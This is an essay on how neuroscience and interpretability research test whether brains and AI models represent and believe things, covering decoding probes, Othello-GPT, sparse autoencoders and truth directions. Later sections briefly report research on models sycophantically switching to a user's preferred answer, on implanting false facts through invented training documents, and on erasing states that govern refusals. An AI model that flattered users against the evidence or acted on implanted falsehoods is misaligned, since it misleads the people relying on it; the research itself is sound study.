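Suppose researchers want to know whether part of someone's visual cortex represents faces. They show the person 500 faces and 500 houses in a scanner that measures blood oxygen, which rises where neurons are more active, in small blocks of tissue (voxels). The usual probe is linear, which means it multiplies each voxel's signal by a weight, adds up the results and classifies the picture as a face if the total passes a threshold. The researchers fit the weights to 800 of the pictures and test the probe on the other 200, because with enough voxels it could fit the first set by chance. If it does reliably better than 50% on the new pictures, they have decoded faces from the region.

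Many neuroscientists then infer what neural activity represents from what can be decoded from it. *Canonical template tracking*, an article on imaging methods, claims that decoding better than chance "informs us of the content of brain representations". In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) use the term *decoder's dictum* for the principle that if we can decode information from patterns of neural activity, this is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They argue that the dictum is false even if information is what fixes content, because we rarely know which information a probe relies on.

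A probe may decode something that a brain area represents without reading the area's representation of it. The primary visual cortex is a useful example, because scientists already know a lot about what its cells do. Cells that respond most to lines at the same angle sit together in columns, which in humans are about 2 millimetres in scale. A typical voxel in a brain scan is larger than that, so it should mix cells with different preferences and give much the same signal for every angle. Yet linear probes can decode from a scan which way a striped pattern was tilted. This may be because the voxels happen to sample the columns unevenly. But the probe could also be relying on a large-scale bias in how the cortex maps the visual field, or on responses to the edges of the pattern. If it relies only on those, it decodes the angle without reading how the cells represent it.

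Even high accuracy does not establish that a brain area represents what a probe decodes from it. In one study that Ritchie and colleagues cite, a probe for visual motion was 86% accurate in the primary visual cortex but only 65% accurate in V5/MT+, an area specialised for motion. A probe can also fail where a representation exists. Recordings from single cells in monkeys show that certain areas strongly represent whose face the monkey is looking at, but a probe could not decode this from scans of the same areas.

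Defenders of decoding can point out that a linear probe resembles a neuron, which also adds up weighted inputs, whereas a more powerful probe might extract information that the brain could not. The signals leaving the eye, for example, contain all the visual information the brain will get about whether a cat is present, but several stages of processing must rearrange them before a weighted sum can extract it. So if a linear probe succeeds, the information seems to be in a form that the next neuron could use. Ritchie and colleagues answer that linear probes are still "greedy", because they use any combination of signals that separates the two conditions. That seems right, since showing that a neuron could use the information doesn't show that any neuron does.

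Decoding also cannot distinguish correct representation from error. Baker and colleagues describe someone who puts on prism glasses that flip the image and at first reaches left for things on the right. The person's visual activity still depends on where things are as reliably as before, so a newly trained probe could locate those things just as well. To say that the visual system misrepresents their location, we have to consider how the person uses that activity.

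One improvement is to compare decoding with behaviour. In a 2007 experiment, people judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. Probes could decode the category of shape from two parts of the visual system. In the lateral occipital cortex, they succeeded only when the person answered correctly, while in the other area they succeeded whether the answer was right or wrong. This suggests that only the first area's information guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues think such evidence is useful but insufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses.

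They recommend testing a psychological model of how the activity leads to the judgement. In two studies, for example, people classified objects faster when the pattern of activity lay further from the probe's boundary between the categories. This resembles the evidence structural theorists want, since relations among the patterns predict people's behaviour. It is better evidence than the probe's accuracy alone, but it is still a correlation.

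### Changing the activity

To see what intervention adds, suppose a network sorts pictures of toy blocks into a red bin and a blue bin. Half the blocks of each colour are cubes and half are balls. A probe on one layer correctly identifies the shape in 950 of 1,000 new pictures, and a probe for colour does equally well.

Researchers now erase information about shape from the layer by removing the differences between the activations for cubes and those for balls, until no new probe can tell the shapes apart better than by guessing. The network still puts all 1,000 blocks in the same bins. The researchers then restore the original activations and alter colour instead, giving red blocks the values typical of blue ones and vice versa. This time, 900 of the blocks go into the other bin.

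Colour and shape can both be decoded from the layer with 95% accuracy, but only colour affects the output. The pictures contained information about shape, and the network did not remove it. On a theory that says representation requires use, the layer represents colour but does not represent shape as far as sorting is concerned.

Neither result is conclusive. A second copy of the shape information might have reached the output by another route. The change to colour might have disrupted the network in some general way. With only two bins, a disrupted network would often put a block in the other one. The researchers could test for general disruption by making equally large changes in random directions, which should move few blocks if disruption is not the cause. They could also use ten colours and ten bins. If blocks given the "green" values then go to the green bin, general disruption is a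 poor explanation.

### Making a patient see faces

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of people with severe epilepsy to find where the seizures start. Researchers can use the same electrodes to alter what these patients see. In 2017 Gerwin Schalk and colleagues reported stimulating a 26-year-old man's fusiform face area, a region that responds more strongly to faces than to other things. He saw a face on whatever he was looking at. *Facephenes* (Neuroskeptic, 2017) describes him seeing one on an orange football and on a featureless box. When the researchers stimulated places that respond to colour, he saw rainbows.

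Stimulating the patient's face area added a face to what he saw, but he said that the objects themselves did not change. Probes can often decode information about other objects from areas that respond most strongly to faces, but if this area also helped him see the box, stimulating it might have changed how the box looked. The evidence comes from one patient, and electric current is a crude way of altering activity, so it supports the claim that the area contributes to seeing faces much better than the claim that it contributes to nothing else.

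The current caused this activity, but the patient saw a face, not anything electrical. This fits theories on which a state's content depends on its usual causes or on what the state is for, rather than on what triggered it this time. It also fits functional role theories, since the activity had its usual effect on what the patient saw and reported.

Stimulating a place in the brain that responds strongly to faces does not always distort the faces a person sees. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes at three places that all responded selectively to faces. Stimulating one of them distorted faces, so that an eye "became someone else's", and made him see a face when his eyes were closed. Stimulating the other two, only a centimetre away, produced no distortions, though they could still play a part in seeing faces. According to *Playing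 the electric light orchestra*, stimulating higher visual areas has made people see faces or whole scenes in some studies, but only simple spots of light or colour in others. This may be because a current at one point cannot reproduce the complex activity that these areas normally support.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns these tests into explicit criteria. In one of her examples, BERT, a 2018 language model, has been further trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical. Suppose it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", and someone suggests that this is because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test that explanation, we need to know what it would mean for BERT to represent a word's part of speech, and to misrepresent it.

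Harding divides a network at some layer. The part below it turns an input *s* into an activation vector *h*(*s*), and the part above turns that vector into an output. A task is a set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. The activations represent a property *Z*, such as part of speech, if they meet three criteria:

1. **Information:** Across the task, the activations carry information about *Z*.
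2. **Use:** The system uses this information to perform the task.
3. **Misrepresentation:** An activation vector could, at least in principle, misrepresent *Z* for some input.

The first criterion relies on mutual information:

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*).

H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property, in bits, and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. A probe's average penalty on new inputs should be at least as large as this remaining uncertainty, so subtracting the penalty from H(*Z*) gives a lower bound on the information the activations carry about the property. In the block example, the uncertainty about shape is 1 bit. If the probe always gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.95 and is right 95% of the time, its average penalty is 0.29 bits. The layer therefore carries at least 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits of information about shape.

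This information is a property of the whole set of activations. A single vector does not vary, so alone it carries no information about anything. We can measure the information in one vector only relative to a way of decoding it, which for Harding is a probe. The more confident the probe's prediction, the more information the vector carries relative to that probe, even if the prediction is wrong.

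For the second criterion, Harding needs an intervention *a* that erases the information in whatever form the upper layers read it. Nobody knows exactly what form that is. She therefore considers every successful probe *g* that is a plausible stand-in for the upper layers, and requires that

H(*g*(*a*(*h*(*s*)))) > H(*g*(*h*(*s*))).

The intervention must make all of these probes less certain. If it leaves everything else unchanged and the output gets worse, the system was using the information. Harding suggests counting only linear probes, and only the smallest that work, but she considers the full list of plausible stand-ins an open problem.

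Erasing one kind of information without changing anything else is also difficult, because one vector can carry several kinds. To choose "waves" rather than "wave" in "The man with the children waves at us", a model might represent both which nouns are singular and which noun is the verb's subject. An attempt to erase the first could damage the second, and the model would then fail because of that damage rather than because it lost the first.

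The third criterion involves two further interventions. Roughly, *modify* makes the stand-in probes assign a false label to the input, and *correct* makes them assign the true one. If BERT rejected the sentence because it represented "waltzes" as a verb, changing the state to the one for a noun should make BERT more likely to accept it. If it still rejects the sentence, the explanation was probably wrong. This test is demanding because the change must have a particular effect that makes sense given the supposed content.

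### Must a representation belong to a task?

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts much of this but has two objections. The first is that representation shouldn't be tied to a single task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, but also how they get between any other two points in the city. If we say only that the map represents the city *for the first journey*, we lose most of its usefulness as an explanation.

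Yetman therefore proposes four conditions that together are enough for representation. The state must carry information about something, the system must be able to exploit this information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state must help cause that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would persist despite minor changes in circumstances. The last two conditions exclude irrelevant information. For example, a map also carries information about the ink the printer had in stock, but its owner does nothing related to the ink.

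The objection is persuasive as a point about explanation. In the block example, it would be rash to conclude that the network never represents shape just because shape did not matter to sorting by colour. But Yetman also accepts that robustness depends on the task and the environment. A driver who follows the rule "take every right turn" may reach the school from anywhere in one city but get lost in the next. Someone has to decide which circumstances matter, so Yetman's account still makes representation relative to a range of conditions, though a broader range than Harding's.

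Yetman's second objection is to the requirement that misrepresentation be possible. Harding wants correct representations to help explain success and incorrect ones to help explain failure. Yetman replies that someone using the same accurate map would fail every time if they always held it the wrong way round. A driver who stayed on the highways would succeed with a map that was right about the highways but wrong about everything else. Success and failure therefore depend on both a representation's accuracy and how a system uses it.

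These examples show that accuracy alone does not explain success, but both maps could still be wrong about something, which is all Harding's criterion requires. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false. One could answer that the internal state of someone who knows that a shop is open would have been mistaken if the shop had closed early. Dropping the criterion would also bring back the disjunction problem, because the mouse's firing could then meet all four of Yetman's conditions for *cat or dog in fog*. A theory of what a state represents, and not only of whether it represents something, needs a way to exclude such contents.

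### Othello-GPT

In a well-known case, researchers used both probes and interventions to study Othello-GPT, a small network trained on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players, black and white, place discs on a board with 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own discs. The trapped discs then change colour.

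In work published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in a game. They trained one version on championship games and another on millions of computer-generated games of random legal moves. The network received only a list of squares, such as E6 and B3, with no information about the rules, the colours or the shape of the board. At its best, as Yetman reports, it chose legal moves 99.99% of the time. They then trained a new copy without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. It still chose legal moves 99.98% of the time, so it could not have relied only on memorised sequences.

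#### The first probes

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong about 20% of the time, only slightly better than the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. Probes with an extra layer, which can combine activations in more complicated ways, were wrong only 1.7% of the time on the network trained on random games, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. This shows that training had produced the information, and that the more powerful probe was not working out the board for itself.

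The researchers next altered the activations until the probe classified a chosen square differently, for example as white instead of black. They then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board, counting each wrongly included or omitted move as an error. Judged against the altered board, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors per case before the intervention and about 0.1 after it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could reach. Those boards cannot have occurred in training, so memorised games cannot easily explain the result.

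#### "Black" or "mine"?

Later in 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found a much simpler code. They trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move), "yours" (belonging to the opponent) or empty. In the later layers, these probes were right more than 99% of the time. The researchers could also change the network's predictions by adding a vector to its activations that moved a disc from "mine" to "yours" or the reverse.

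A little arithmetic explains why the earlier linear probes had done so badly. Write +1 for black and −1 for white, both for the colour of a disc and for the player about to move. Then

ownership = colour × player to move,

where +1 means "mine" and −1 means "yours". A black disc is "mine" on black's turn and "yours" on white's. To recover its colour from its ownership, a probe has to multiply by whose turn it is, and a linear probe cannot multiply two activations together. It could still detect empty squares, but it needed an extra layer to distinguish black from white. The network had a simple code, which looked complicated because the researchers had chosen the wrong labels.

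Anyone who knows whose turn it is can work out a disc's colour from its owner, or its owner from its colour, so the amount of information doesn't decide between the two labels. But the rule for a legal move concerns one's own discs and the opponent's, whatever their colours, so a network that tracks ownership can apply the same processing on every turn. Ownership therefore explains more directly how the network finds legal moves, which makes it the better candidate on Shea's theory. "Belongs to whoever moves next" would be a more accurate label than "mine", though, because the network predicts both players' moves and doesn't own any discs.

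The state might also be about something other than a board. The random games were not played on a physical board, so at most the state could represent an abstract position in the game. It could instead represent whatever features of the list of moves help to predict the next one. This is a serious alternative on theories that emphasise what training rewarded, because the network succeeded by predicting moves. The interventions make it less attractive, since what they changed is most easily described by naming a square and saying who holds it. But they do not rule out a content that matches the board only as far as the board affects the next move.

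#### Later tests

Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this kind of network more strictly in 2024. A network that keeps track of the board should predict the same continuations after two lists of moves if they lead to the same position, and different continuations if they don't. The Othello network trained on random games did well on these tests. The one trained on championship games did badly, even though nearly all the moves it predicted were legal.

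They also trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks nearly always suggested a possible next turn, but the street map that best fitted their output contained streets that do not exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, forcing detours, one network's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%. By Yetman's standard, its behaviour was robust on ordinary journeys but not on ones with detours.

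In 2025 Vafa and colleagues further trained Othello networks to output the whole board. The networks often got squares wrong, but the incorrect boards tended to allow the same legal moves as the correct ones. This suggests that those networks had learned about the board mainly as a guide to which moves could come next. The earlier interventions still show that one network used information about individual squares. But the new result shows that a network can represent part of a situation without having a complete model of it, and that neither legal output nor a successful probe is enough to establish how much it represents.

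### Labelling features

In the Othello experiments, researchers knew which property to look for, but sparse autoencoders are useful when researchers don't know this in advance. Individual units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label. One explanation is *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

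A layer with only two dimensions can store *cat*, *bridge* and *Rome* by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. When only *cat* is active, with a strength of 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −½. If the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, only *cat* remains. When *cat* and *bridge* are both active at that strength, their readings each fall to ½, so the code works best if features rarely occur together.

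A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions from activations alone. In a common design, it turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer list *f* and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = max(0, *Wx* + *b*) and *x̂* = *Vf* + *c*.

Training adjusts *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* to reduce ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ∑*f*ᵢ. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the vector, and the second penalises active entries, so most entries stay at zero. Each entry corresponds to one direction in the original layer, and researchers treat that direction as a feature.

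In 2024 the AI company Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3 Sonnet. According to Chalmers, the autoencoder had 34 million units, of which only about 100 were active at a time. One unit became active when the model received text about the Golden Gate Bridge or pictures of it. When the researchers amplified the corresponding activity in the model, Claude began to talk about the bridge obsessively. These results suggest that the activity carried information about the bridge and affected the model's behaviour.

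The label could still be wrong. Other bridges might also activate the feature, either in error or because its content is broader than the label. The experiment also doesn't show whether the feature is about the bridge or about the way people write about it, since amplifying it would probably make the model write about the bridge in either case.

Another feature, labelled "sycophancy", was active when the model was being sycophantic. Chalmers points out that one can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may mark a disposition rather than a concept. To test this, researchers could see whether the feature becomes active when the model gives a blunt, neutral summary of a story about a flatterer. They could also check whether amplifying it makes the model flatter its users or talk about flattery. If the feature affected only the model's manner, the label would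 describe what the feature does rather than what it represents.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that the word "feature" is one source of confusion, because researchers use it sometimes for a vehicle, such as a direction in a layer, and sometimes for a content, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. An autoencoder finds directions, but further evidence is needed to establish what, if anything, each one represents.

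Individual features also don't express whole thoughts. If the features for *Greg*, *Maria*, *Italy* and *France* are all active, we still don't know who lives where. Chalmers describes work from 2024 that tries to recover this information. One probe identifies names, another identifies countries, and a third determines which name goes with which country, which yields a proposition such as *Greg lives in Italy*. This works only for kinds of proposition that the researchers have prepared for in advance.

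#### Feature methods in late 2026

By late 2026, researchers had documented serious problems with these methods. With a larger autoencoder, one feature may split into several narrower ones, and training from a different random starting point may produce a different set of features. A general feature may also stay inactive where a more specific one is active instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists all of these failures, along with duplicate features and "dead" ones that are never active.

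Splitting is a problem if a network has one correct set of features, which Williams and colleagues doubt. Biologists study organisms, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and different ways of dividing up a network might likewise suit different questions. This answer is reasonable when a feature for bridges splits into features for particular bridges, but it helps less when two runs of the same method give unrelated results.

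Another language model often proposes the labels, and researchers check how well each label predicts when its feature is active in new text. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that this establishes only a correlation, and that such labels can score well even on random structure. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

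This supports part of the complaint by Weatherby and colleagues that researchers mistake products of their method for real things. A good label score alone does not show that a feature is real. The result casts less doubt on a feature that also has a specific effect when researchers change it, such as the ownership of squares in Othello-GPT. Joshi and colleagues warn that an intervention supports a claim only about the prompts and changes that researchers tested. Erasing a state might stop a model from refusing harmful requests on one set of prompts but not on another. Shi and colleagues therefore grade claims on a scale from the presence of a feature in the activations to an explanation of what the network computes, and a successful probe supports only a claim near the bottom of that scale.

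### What experiments could decide

Further experiments could settle many disputes about particular states. If researchers are unsure whether a feature means *cat* or *fur*, they can test whether images of hairless cats or fur coats activate it, then alter the feature to see whether the network treats the input as an animal or as something soft. In cases like this, largely the same results would matter under each theory.

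Experiments on a network's present activity cannot show whether its history affects the content of its states. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe two models with identical weights but different training. Every probe and intervention would give the same result in both, even if their states referred to different things.

Experiments cannot distinguish contents that occur together in every possible test, such as *rabbit* and *momentary stage of a rabbit*. The results from Othello-GPT do not count against the view that all original content comes from experience, because they do not show that the network is conscious.

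Shea and Egan could also accept everything the experiments showed about how Othello-GPT uses the state for a square and still disagree about whether "who holds the square" is that state's content or only a useful gloss.

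## What it takes for an AI system to have a belief

Even if a state of Othello-GPT means that black holds the square E4, it does not follow that the network believes this. A human player can know that black holds E4, hope for it, or suppose it in order to work out the next move. These states have the same content, so a theory of belief has to explain how they differ.

### The same content in different attitudes

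Suppose a language model is planning a visitor's day, and its activations include a state that means *the museum is closed today*. The model may have judged that the museum is closed, or it may be supposing so to prepare a second plan, or keeping track of what the visitor thinks. If the model were instead helping the museum's staff prepare for building work, closing the museum might be its goal. The features for *museum* and *closed* could be active in all of these cases.

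Philosophers usually distinguish attitudes by their functional roles. Suppose a model is planning a visitor's day. If it judges that a museum is closed, it leaves the museum out of the plan and tells the visitor not to buy a ticket. A supposition that the museum is closed affects only the reasoning that depends on it, and a record that the visitor thinks so affects only the model's predictions of what the visitor will do. This account of attitudes is compatible with the view that causes or selection fix content.

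Chalmers distinguishes between standing beliefs, which are stored in a network's weights, and current judgements, which occur in its activations. For example, a model might have the standing belief that a museum is closed on Mondays, and judge that the museum is closed today when a visitor mentions that it is Monday.

This distinction matters for an argument by Grace Helton, which Goldstein and Levinstein discuss. Helton holds that anyone who believes something ought to give it up when they meet strong evidence against it, and that they ought to do so only if they can. A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so its stored states seem not to count as beliefs. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that active judgements can change during a conversation, for instance when the visitor says that the museum now opens on Mondays. They allow that models might therefore have active beliefs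 but no stored ones. Even that concession may be unnecessary, because we still say that people with severe amnesia believe they grew up in a certain town, though they may be unable to revise that belief for more than a few minutes.

### Four standards for a belief-like state

Economists can find out what people believe by offering them bets, but a model cannot collect winnings and may have no preference for them. Researchers can, however, read and alter every activation in a model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) therefore proposes looking for beliefs inside the model, as internal states that mark a sentence as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

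Suppose researchers find a *truth direction* in one layer of a model, a linear formula that scores each sentence the model reads. "Paris is in France" scores +2 and "Paris is in Spain" scores −2. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for treating such a score as a measure of belief, and a state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is *accuracy*. The score should be right about most questions whose answers we expect the model to know, such as where large cities are, but it need not be right about free will or the future of the economy. Accuracy is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs so well. This standard rests on the same assumption as Davidson's principle of charity, that a believer is mostly right about ordinary matters.

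*Coherence* requires the scores to fit together logically. If "Paris is in France" scores +2, "Paris is not in France" should score below zero, and joining two sentences with "and" should give the same score in either order. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but a coherent model would not give both a high score.

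*Uniformity* requires one formula to work for every topic. Suppose true sentences about plants scored −2 and false ones +2. Researchers could still read the model's view of plants by reversing the sign, but they would need a separate formula for that, and they could not rely on either one for a new topic.

The last standard is *use*. Suppose a customer wants the cheaper of two record players, which cost $50 and $75. Researchers alter the model's activations so that "75 is bigger than 50" gets a negative score. If the model then recommends the $75 player on the grounds that it is cheaper, it was probably using the state as a belief. This test is harder than the one for Othello-GPT because the effects of a belief depend on the believer's goals. True beliefs would help a model trying to deceive the customer just as much as one trying to inform them.

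Accuracy and use are close to Harding's criteria for representation in general, while coherence and uniformity are specific to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein warn that other properties could meet the accuracy and coherence standards about as well as truth does. If most Westerners believe a sentence, it is usually true and usually consistent with the other sentences they believe, so a score might track popular opinion instead of truth.

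Uniformity is the hardest standard to defend as a condition on belief. Herrmann and Levinstein justify it by its usefulness to researchers, and they accept that a model that tracked truth differently in different domains would have beliefs in some sense. We would still say that people have beliefs if the brain turned out to store facts about faces and facts about numbers in different ways.

### Why the first truth probes failed

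In 2022 and 2023, several groups reported that they could tell from a model's activations what it held true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a probe on sentences labelled true or false, in effect relying on accuracy. Collin Burns and colleagues used no labels and in effect relied on coherence, by looking for a score that was consistent across related sentences.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell had trained their probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" but not on negated ones such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Levinstein and Herrmann report that accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they included negations, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences. Burns's method also gave unreliable results when they rephrased sentences with negations.

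A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's activations record whether a city and a country belong together, with +1 for Paris and France and −1 for Paris and Spain. Write +1 for a sentence without "not" and −1 for a sentence with it. Then

truth = match × sentence type,

where +1 means true and −1 means false. In sentences without "not", truth and match are the same, so a probe trained on them may learn to read the match. It will then call "Paris is not in France" true. A linear probe cannot correct for the "not", for the same reason that early linear probes could not tell black discs from white in Othello-GPT.

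### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that the models were at fault, not the probes. They trained probes on affirmative sentences about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with the weakest model, Llama-2-7B, and succeeded on all six with the strongest, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Probes on a model with random weights scored close to chance, so the probes were not creating the truth direction.

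These results suggest that more capable models represent truth more consistently, but the standard for success was low. Bao and colleagues gave the probe pairs of one true and one false sentence and measured how often it scored the true one higher. They counted any rate above 0.5, the rate expected from guessing, as a success. They also probed each model at a single layer.

How well a probe detects truth depends heavily on the layer it reads. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models. In the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes for simple facts about cities were almost perfect from layer 4. But on negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored close to 0, getting nearly every pair backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well. At layer 7, a direction that reverses under negation accounted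 for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and one that does not reverse accounted for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and the second accounted for more after that. Bao and colleagues had probed their models of this size at layers 12 and 13, so some of the failures they attributed to the model may have been due to the layer.

Poulis and colleagues also tested sentences whose truth has to be worked out, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. For these sentences, truth became readable only in later layers, and probes trained on simple facts were much less reliable. Instructing the model to judge whether a sentence was correct also changed the truth direction. A probe may therefore detect a judgement that the model made only because it was instructed to.

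Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested five kinds of truth, including empirical truths, truths of logic and truths within fiction. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. This is mixed evidence that the probes detect beliefs, because the true sentences included one about Frodo carrying the Ring to Mordor, which readers don't believe really happened. The direction the probes find may instead mark what is correct to say in a context. Alternatively, the model may believe, as readers do, that this happens in the story.

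The same probes barely worked on *sycophantic* answers. Ying and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct a science or mathematics question, then asked it again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer. The probes scored only about 0.55 at separating cases in which the model switched to the user's answer from cases in which it kept its original one. A probe trained on all the kinds of data together did well, which shows that some direction covers them all. But when the researchers pushed the model's activations along such a general direction, the model performed slightly worse, whereas pushing them along subject-specific directions made it more confident in correct answers. So the directions that best met the standard of uniformity did badly on the standard of use.

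### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

Researchers can also give a model a false belief and test how far it behaves like a real one. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to implant 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They compared three methods:

- A prompt written to be as convincing as possible told the model the false fact.
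- An editing method changed particular weights that were associated with the fact.
- Further training used 40,000 invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that took the fact for granted, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. To test whether the model relied on it, the researchers asked it for smart-oven software, bakery safety rules and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance costs. Prompting the model and training it on documents both made it use the false temperature in tasks like these, but editing its weights mostly did not.

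The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, or by having another model argue against them for four turns. Prompted models often gave up the false fact, while models trained on documents usually defended it unless it contradicted basic knowledge. The trained models' internal states for the more plausible false facts also resembled those for genuine knowledge.

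The prompted model resembles someone who accepts a supposition for the duration of a task. It had the content and acted on it in many contexts, but did not hold on to it. The experiment therefore separates supposition from belief, which would look alike in most ordinary conversations. However, greater robustness is not always a sign of belief, because the other model's arguments against the false facts were often good, and a believer who responds to evidence should sometimes be persuaded by them.

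The model with the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Chalmers suggests treating such cases as what Eric Schwitzgebel calls *in-between believing*, in which a person has no definite belief but acts as if they believed something in some contexts and not in others. This describes the model better than saying simply that it believes the law or that it doesn't.

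*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) uses a much weaker notion of belief, in which a belief is a representation that guides the model's response, whether or not the model holds it true. The researchers asked three models questions such as what the capital of France is, after telling them, for example, that according to an encyclopaedia it is New York. They measured the proportion of layers and reasoning steps at which they could decode "Paris" from the model's activations, and subtracted the proportion at which they could decode "New York". In the model Gemma, the typical difference was 0.45 with no false claim, −0.22 when the claim came from an anonymous Reddit post and −0.40 when it came from the encyclopaedia. Amplifying one answer's representation made the models give that answer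 in 67% to 85% of cases.

These results show that the representations affect the answer, but not that the affected state is a belief. The difference in Gemma was largest, at −0.49, when the prompt included an instruction to treat the user's claims as authoritative. A person given that instruction might say "New York" without believing it.

### Representation without settled dispositions to act

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the main conditions for representation set by theories of content. Probes show that a model's activations carry information, and interventions show that the activations affect its output. For example, changing the representation of "these" from plural to singular should make "apple" more likely to follow than "apples". A small network trained on a kind of arithmetic first memorised its examples and then developed a general method, which suggests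 that networks can reason as well as recall. As evidence of structure, they cite an experiment in which GPT-3 saw grids containing a single 1, with examples labelled only "north" or "east", and could then label the south and west correctly. They also count training as a form of selection, which is another of the conditions.

The case for some kind of representation is strong, but the evidence for the different conditions comes largely from different systems. A theory that combined the conditions would require a single state to meet them all, and this evidence does not show that any state does.

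Belief also requires dispositions to act, and Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence undecided on whether AI systems have them. Coding agents seem to, since they divide a large task into parts, write and test code, and change the plan when something fails. The objections are that the user sets the agent's goals, that many agents begin each session with no memory of the last, and that training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies instead of a stable set of aims. The first objection seems weak, because an employee who adopts an employer's goal still wants to achieve it. An agent that keeps notes between sessions at least partly avoids the second.

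They consider instability the most serious problem, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. Smolin and Wilder's later experiment reduces this worry for capable models, whose decisions stayed consistent when the wording changed, but it covered only single judgements, not long-term aims.

### Must a belief aim at truth?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a reason to doubt that some models have beliefs even if their states represent the world. Someone who imagines being the head chef of a restaurant makes no mistake if they are not. Someone who *believes* it does, however much the belief improves their confidence. The argument continues as follows:

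1. A state is a belief only if being false is enough to make it defective.
2. In a model trained only to predict text, a state is defective only if it makes the predictions worse.
3. A false state can help to predict text.
4. Therefore no state of such a model is a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein object to inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected people for reproduction, but people still track the truth because it helps them reproduce. Chalmers similarly suggests that predicting text very well may require mostly true beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues can accept that a model's states are mostly true, because their point is that a false state need not be defective. A simplified, false picture of the world would do its job perfectly if it predicted the text better.

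The comparison with evolution is still a problem for the view that the standard for a state comes only from the process that produced it, because human beliefs would then seem to aim at reproduction rather than truth. Papineau's reply about useful false beliefs helps for people, because their beliefs also have the function of guiding action and normally fail at it when they are false. A text predictor lacks this link between truth and success, since it predicts well by following a writer even when the writer is wrong. If it continues an essay by someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a state with that content would be part of how it represents the writer, so the state would attribute the belief to the writer rather than be the predictor's own belief.

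Hofweber and colleagues conclude only that models trained purely on prediction generally lack beliefs. They think that fine-tuning can make truth part of the standard if raters reward true answers. Training on text chosen for its truth could do the same, and so could a camera, by making the correctness of the model's states depend on what is in front of the camera. They admit that raters may reward answers they believe, whether or not those answers are true. Training on real outcomes avoids this problem, and children still have beliefs even though they learn from teachers who reward answers in the same way.

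The proposal about chosen text is less convincing. It implies that two identical models trained on the same true sentences might differ in whether they have beliefs, merely because only one developer had picked the sentences for being true.

### Logging an AI system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a practical goal for this research. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, then a judgement, with a probability of 0.8, that moving the queen to f8 will win, then the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. A complete log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. A useful log would cover only active or important attitudes. It might also record the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism behind it.

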